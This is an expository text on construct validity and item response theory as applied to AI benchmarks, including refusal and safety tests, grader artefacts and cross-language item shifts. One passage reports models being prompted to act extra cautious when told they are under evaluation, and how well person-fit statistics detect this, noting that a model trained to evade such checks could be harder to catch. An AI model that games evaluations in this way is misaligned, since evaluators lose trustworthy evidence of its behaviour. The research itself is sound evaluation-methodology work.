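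In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety predicts this pattern. If the test measured ambition, its scores should also correlate with career aims, so that interpretation becomes much less plausible. When a prediction fails, however, the method does not show whether the test, the other measure or the theory is at fault.

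For a score called "navigation ability", the network might predict that success falls as routes get longer and have more turns. Agents with high scores should also be good at finding their way back and at taking a new short cut when the usual path is blocked. Reward size and wall colour should have little effect on success. Each confirmed prediction makes the name more credible.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this view, validation research should study how the attribute produces the scores, not how the attribute relates to others. Evidence for navigation ability would then have to show that the agent has something like an internal map or a process for planning routes, and that changing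 it changes the score. If the agent is a neural network, an experimenter could scramble its internal record of its location and see whether it gets lost while still recognising the reward.

An agent that just keeps the wall on its left will always reach the exit of a maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, and it will take longer on longer routes, as the network predicts. But it has no map, so by Borsboom's definition its score does not measure map-based planning, however well the score fits the predictions. A researcher who relied on the network would discover this only by testing a prediction that fails for a wall-follower, such as the one about short cuts.

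Networks are also seldom detailed enough to single out one attribute. Many attributes are associated with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, so these two relations cannot define intelligence. In practice, many psychologists do not test a network at all. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The causal definition is also hard to apply, because researchers often know too little about the inside of a person or a program to trace the cause. The two approaches seem most useful together, with the network supplying predictions to test and the causal definition specifying what the tests are meant to establish.

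Borsboom's definition also does not require the attribute to be the *only* cause of the results, so the hidden-reward task is a valid test of navigation, memory and object permanence at once. A tester still has to find out how much each ability contributes, which the definition does not cover.

Cronbach and Meehl show how correlations can put limits on the share of a test's reliable variation that reflects the ability it is named after. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on laboratory problems that need an original solution, perhaps at least 36 percent (0.60²) does reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity would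 then be between 36 and 84 percent. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative because the test and the laboratory problems may share something besides creativity.

### When two tests share only a format

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* as a way to detect that kind of overlap. The tester measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations. *Convergent evidence* is a high correlation between different methods of measuring the same trait. *Discriminant evidence* is a low correlation between measures of different traits, including those that use the same method.

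Suppose that navigation and memory are unrelated, and that a tester measures both in the simulated arena and both with written multiple-choice questions. Each score is

$$S = 0.5 \times \text{trait} + 0.7 \times \text{skill with the format} + \text{random error}$$

where the traits and the two format skills are all unrelated, and every term except the error has a variance of 1 before weighting. The error makes up the rest of each score's variance, which is also 1. Two tests of the same trait in different formats then correlate at 0.5² = 0.25, and two tests of different traits in the same format at 0.7² = 0.49. The diagonal shows each test's correlation with a repetition of itself.

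| | Navigation, arena | Memory, arena | Navigation, written | Memory, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, arena | 0.74 | | | |
| Memory, arena | 0.49 | 0.74 | | |
| Navigation, written | 0.25 | 0 | 0.74 | |
| Memory, written | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Navigation and memory scores correlate when the tests share a format but not when the formats differ, so a common spatial ability is unlikely to explain the correlation. The two navigation tests also correlate less with each other than each does with a memory test in its own format. A tester who had only the two written tests would see a correlation of 0.49 and might conclude that navigation and memory depend on a common spatial ability.

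Factor analysis would not correct the mistake, because it would produce reproducible components that represent the test formats. The first two principal components of this matrix have eigenvalues of 1.74 and 1.24, and the Kaiser rule keeps both. After rotation, the two arena tests each load 0.86 on one component, and the two written tests each load 0.86 on the other.

Averaging over formats helps. If a tester measured each trait in the same ten unrelated formats, the correlation between the two averages would fall from 0.49 to 0.15, and the correlation between the navigation average and true navigation ability would rise from 0.5 to 0.88.

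Few studies of language models have varied the format in this way. Ilić's general factor is based mostly on one multiple-choice benchmark, so it could partly be skill at multiple choice. When answers are free-form, scores also depend on the program that grades them.

### Refusal tests that disagree

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis so far of what safety benchmarks measure. It covers eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models. The researchers used a two-parameter item response model to estimate each language model's level on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on these levels for the 134 language models with valid results on all eight benchmarks. They found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, contextual harm and truthfulness.

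| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | What grades the answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Specially trained language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
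| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for fixed phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Search for fixed phrases | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | Text-similarity program | Truthfulness |

The convergent evidence is good for some of the refusal tests and poor for others. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but the five benchmarks meant to test refusal of harmful requests are spread over all three factors. Do-Not-Answer is on the same factor as TruthfulQA, and the name "truthfulness" fits poorly for a test of whether a model declines dangerous requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise patterns of loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs.

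The factors in the table may instead reflect how the benchmarks are graded. All four benchmarks on the first factor use a language model as the judge, and the two on the second are the only ones graded by searching for fixed phrases. If the search looks for wordings like "I cannot", a model that declines in some other way will count as having complied. Models that use the stock phrases would then do well on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, however they handle harm in context. This explanation is less likely for the third factor, since its two benchmarks use different kinds of grader. Regrading the AdvBench answers with a language model would be an easy check. If AdvBench then joined HarmBench on the first factor, that would suggest the second factor, "contextual harm", mostly reflected the grading method.

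The number of factors is uncertain too. One factor explains 47 percent of the variation and fits badly, two explain 69 percent and three explain 77. Some of the criteria favour three factors, while one version of parallel analysis keeps only two. An analysis of the individual items found a clear gain from a second dimension and a smaller one from a third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the finding of at least two dimensions as robust. The second and third factors are based on only two benchmarks each, so adding a few more tests could easily rearrange them.

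The first factor is the most convincing. Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests evidently refuse more harmless ones too. An average of all eight benchmarks hides this. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the five tests of harmful requests and lose marks only on the tests that reward answering, so it could look safer than a more discerning model.

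### What one refusal score contains

Even a single benchmark can combine several abilities or tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. Four of the leaderboard's datasets seem to target this tendency. In three of them, nearly every model passes nearly every item, so only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67 percent, separates the models.

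HarmBench contains direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues took the answers of 81 language models to 398 items, hid a fifth of them, and predicted the hidden answers using statistical models with one or more dimensions. The best one-dimensional model gave the actual answers an average probability of about 72 percent (a geometric mean, calculated from the published log-loss). A model with a separate dimension for each kind of request reached 77 percent and did better in all five random divisions of the data.

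Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The copyright dimension correlates at only 0.45 with the dimension for direct requests and 0.60 with the one for embedded requests, while those two correlate with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues sensibly suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, so a model that never memorised it can pass without refusing anything. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but only slightly, at about 76 percent compared with 75 percent.

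That remaining difference may not reflect two kinds of refusal. Direct and embedded requests differ partly in format, and a model may miss a harmful request because it is buried in a long text. Stewart and colleagues accept that their result does not establish two distinct constructs.

They begin from Borsboom's definition and conclude that the HarmBench score does not measure a single tendency to refuse. That conclusion is well supported, especially for copyright. But their test is stricter than the definition, which allows a score to have several causes. A tendency to refuse harmful requests may well exist and affect the results alongside memorisation. HarmBench would then be valid for refusal in Borsboom's sense, although its total score could still rank two models in the wrong order.

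### Items that work differently for different groups

If a score measures one ability, test-takers with the same level of it should have the same chance of passing any given item, whichever group they belong to. An item for which this is not true has *differential item functioning*. A difference in average scores is not enough to establish it, since one group may have more of the ability. On HarmBench, models available only through their developers' services scored 0.78 on average and openly downloadable ones 0.51, but no item showed differential item functioning once the researchers matched the models on estimated ability.

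Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic and found 13 items on which models with similar overall scores had clearly different pass rates. When they matched the models separately within each kind of request, only one such item was left.

A mixture of tendencies can produce this pattern without any faulty items. Suppose half the items are direct requests and half concern copyright. One developer's models pass 90 percent of the direct requests and 50 percent of the copyright items, while another's pass 60 and 80 percent. Both average 70 percent, so a tester would treat them as equally able and find a gap of 30 percentage points on a typical item of either kind. Matching models on the copyright score alone would remove the gap on copyright items. It would also hide any real difference in how the two developers had trained their models to handle copyright, which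 is why Stewart and colleagues do not claim that such differences are absent. The search could also find only large differences, because it had just 32 models divided into three bands of ability.

The grading may also have contributed. A model passed an item only if two judges gave its response a perfect rating, and one of those judges was OpenAI's GPT-4o. If GPT-4o rates OpenAI's style of refusal more generously, some items could look easier for OpenAI's models.

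A single test-taker can also answer a test unusually. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for this with *person-fit* statistics, which measure how improbable a pattern of answers is at the test-taker's estimated ability. Someone who fails easy items and passes hard ones, like Ben in the three-item test, fits badly. To make language models appear safer than usual on HarmBench, the researchers told them that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. Person-fit flagged 90 percent of the runs in which this instruction applied to only one category of harm, and 97 percent of those in which it applied only when a certain phrase appeared. The same threshold also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models.

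When the instruction applied to every item, the person-fit check caught only 35 percent of the runs, because a model that is cautious throughout looks like a model with a higher ability. Comparing the new estimate with an older one for the same model caught 84 percent, but this requires an earlier result that reflects the model's real ability. The experiment also used simple instructions, and a model trained to evade such checks could be much harder to catch.

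### From people to machines, and from English to Swahili

The general requirement is *measurement invariance*. An item is invariant if its relation to the ability is the same in every group:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \text{group}) = P(x \mid \theta)$$

A test can meet this requirement partially. It might measure the same ability in two groups but discriminate better in one of them, or discriminate equally well in both but differ in difficulty. A tester can compare scores between the groups only if the difficulties match as well.

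A test validated on people may not measure the same ability in a machine. In a digit-span test, a person hears a series of digits and repeats them, and failing at ten digits reflects a limited working memory. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so the test mainly measures its ability to copy. Digit span correlates with reasoning in people, but that is no reason to expect a model that copies a thousand digits to reason well. Some causes of differences between test-takers also apply to only one group, as model size does to language models.

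Even when a test measures the same ability in people and language models, comparing them can be misleading if the items are harder for one group. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for models, perhaps because it relies on a picture. If a person and a model both have an ability of 1, the person passes such items 73 percent of the time and the model 27 percent. A tester who used the human difficulty for both would estimate the model's ability as −1 instead of 1.

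If every item were harder for models by the same amount, the results would look the same as if the models had less of the ability. Testers therefore need *anchor items*, which they assume are equally difficult for both groups, to measure shifts in the other items. They cannot prove from the results that the anchors have not shifted too.

Translation allows a cleaner test of invariance, because researchers can give the same models the same items in several languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models 250 arithmetic word problems in 11 languages and 400 questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU in seven. They fitted item response models separately for each language. The table shows the average rank correlation between languages for each item property.

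| Property of the items | Arithmetic problems | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

An item that is hard in one language tends to be hard in another, but how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones in one language barely predicts how sharply it does so in another. The figure for guessing is hard to interpret for the arithmetic problems, because a model has to produce a number and has almost no chance of guessing it.

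Dhar and colleagues then used the items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and compared the others with their English versions. On average, 48 percent of the arithmetic problems and 32 percent of the knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English, after adjusting for the overall difficulty of the language. For these items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of shifted knowledge questions, at 69 percent, and tied with Telugu for the highest share of shifted arithmetic problems.

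Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected items, which would help if the translation is at fault. But a model may also lack a few particular Swahili words, and then even a perfect translation would be harder for it than the original. Such an item measures both arithmetic and Swahili, as a word problem measures both arithmetic and reading. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Larger models generally know these languages better, so their results might shift less.

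The rankings of models were more stable than the properties of the items. Dhar and colleagues picked the more informative half of the items in one language and used them to rank models whose results had not been used to pick the items. For arithmetic, this ranking typically correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking on the full test in another language. For the knowledge questions, the correlation was 0.88 when they selected items with the Rasch model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model, which relies on the less stable properties. A benchmark can thus rank models in much the same order in two languages even when many of its items behave differently.

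### What a benchmark's authors should have to show

Several groups have tried to turn these ideas into requirements for AI evaluation. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in how they defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored results. Only about 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review recommends, among other things, that benchmark authors define the phenomenon they want to measure, keep other abilities out of the task as far as possible, analyse errors and justify the claim that the benchmark measures that phenomenon.

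Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels that benchmark papers often conflate: a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements. For refusal, the broad concept might be safety, the definition might be declining dangerous requests while answering harmless ones, and the instrument would be a set of prompts with a grader. Separating the levels makes it easier to locate a fault. For example, a grader that searches for fixed phrases is a fault in the instrument, while leaving out harmless requests is a fault in the definition, which better grading would not fix.

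*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, starts instead from the claim someone wants to make. Showing that a model answers a certain kind of exam question correctly takes little more than a good sample of those questions. Showing that the model can reason also takes evidence that links the questions to reasoning and rules out other explanations. This approach seems the most practical of the three for people who have to use existing benchmarks, because the same score can be adequate evidence for a narrow claim and far too weak for a broad one.

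### Prediction as evidence

Accurate prediction on new tasks is an attractive test because anyone can check it without agreeing on a theory. Kearns counts it in favour of a model of capabilities if its estimates predict scores on benchmarks that weren't used to produce them. This is reasonable up to a point. An estimate that reflected only leaked answers or the quirks of one benchmark should be of little use on another, so accurate prediction shows that the estimate contains some information that applies more widely.

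An inferred ability can predict scores on new tasks without being the ability it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks but uses a block test because its scores predict something the employer cares about. The scores can predict it well even if nobody knows what the test measures. A language model's release date would also predict its score on a new benchmark fairly well, since newer models tend to be better at most things, but delaying a finished model's release by a year would not make it more capable.

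When tests share a format, a test can seem to measure the ability it is named after even if it mostly measures something else. In the invented matrix, the written navigation test correlates more strongly with written memory scores (0.49) than with navigation in the arena (0.25). Someone who checked it only against other written tests would see that it predicted well but not that most of its success came from the format. An explanation can be wrong even when its predictions are nearly perfect, as with the invented agent that supposedly had a platform problem.

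The most informative tests are those for which rival explanations predict different results. If "navigation ability" is just skill at following walls, an agent with a high score should fail in a maze where no wall connects the goal to the outer wall. If the agent uses an internal map, it should succeed. Failure would be evidence against the name, even if the score had correctly predicted performance in a thousand ordinary mazes.

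Changing the test-taker can be even more informative, since it comes closer to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for. Researchers can do this by disabling parts of a language model or by training the test-taker. Cronbach and Meehl describe how to interpret the effects of one kind of training, coaching. If coaching improves both a pupil's schoolwork and the pupil's score on an intelligence test, the higher score counts in the test's favour. If only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The same check works for an agent that has practised in the arena. A higher arena score with no improvement in unfamiliar mazes would mean that practice had not improved the agent's general navigation ability.
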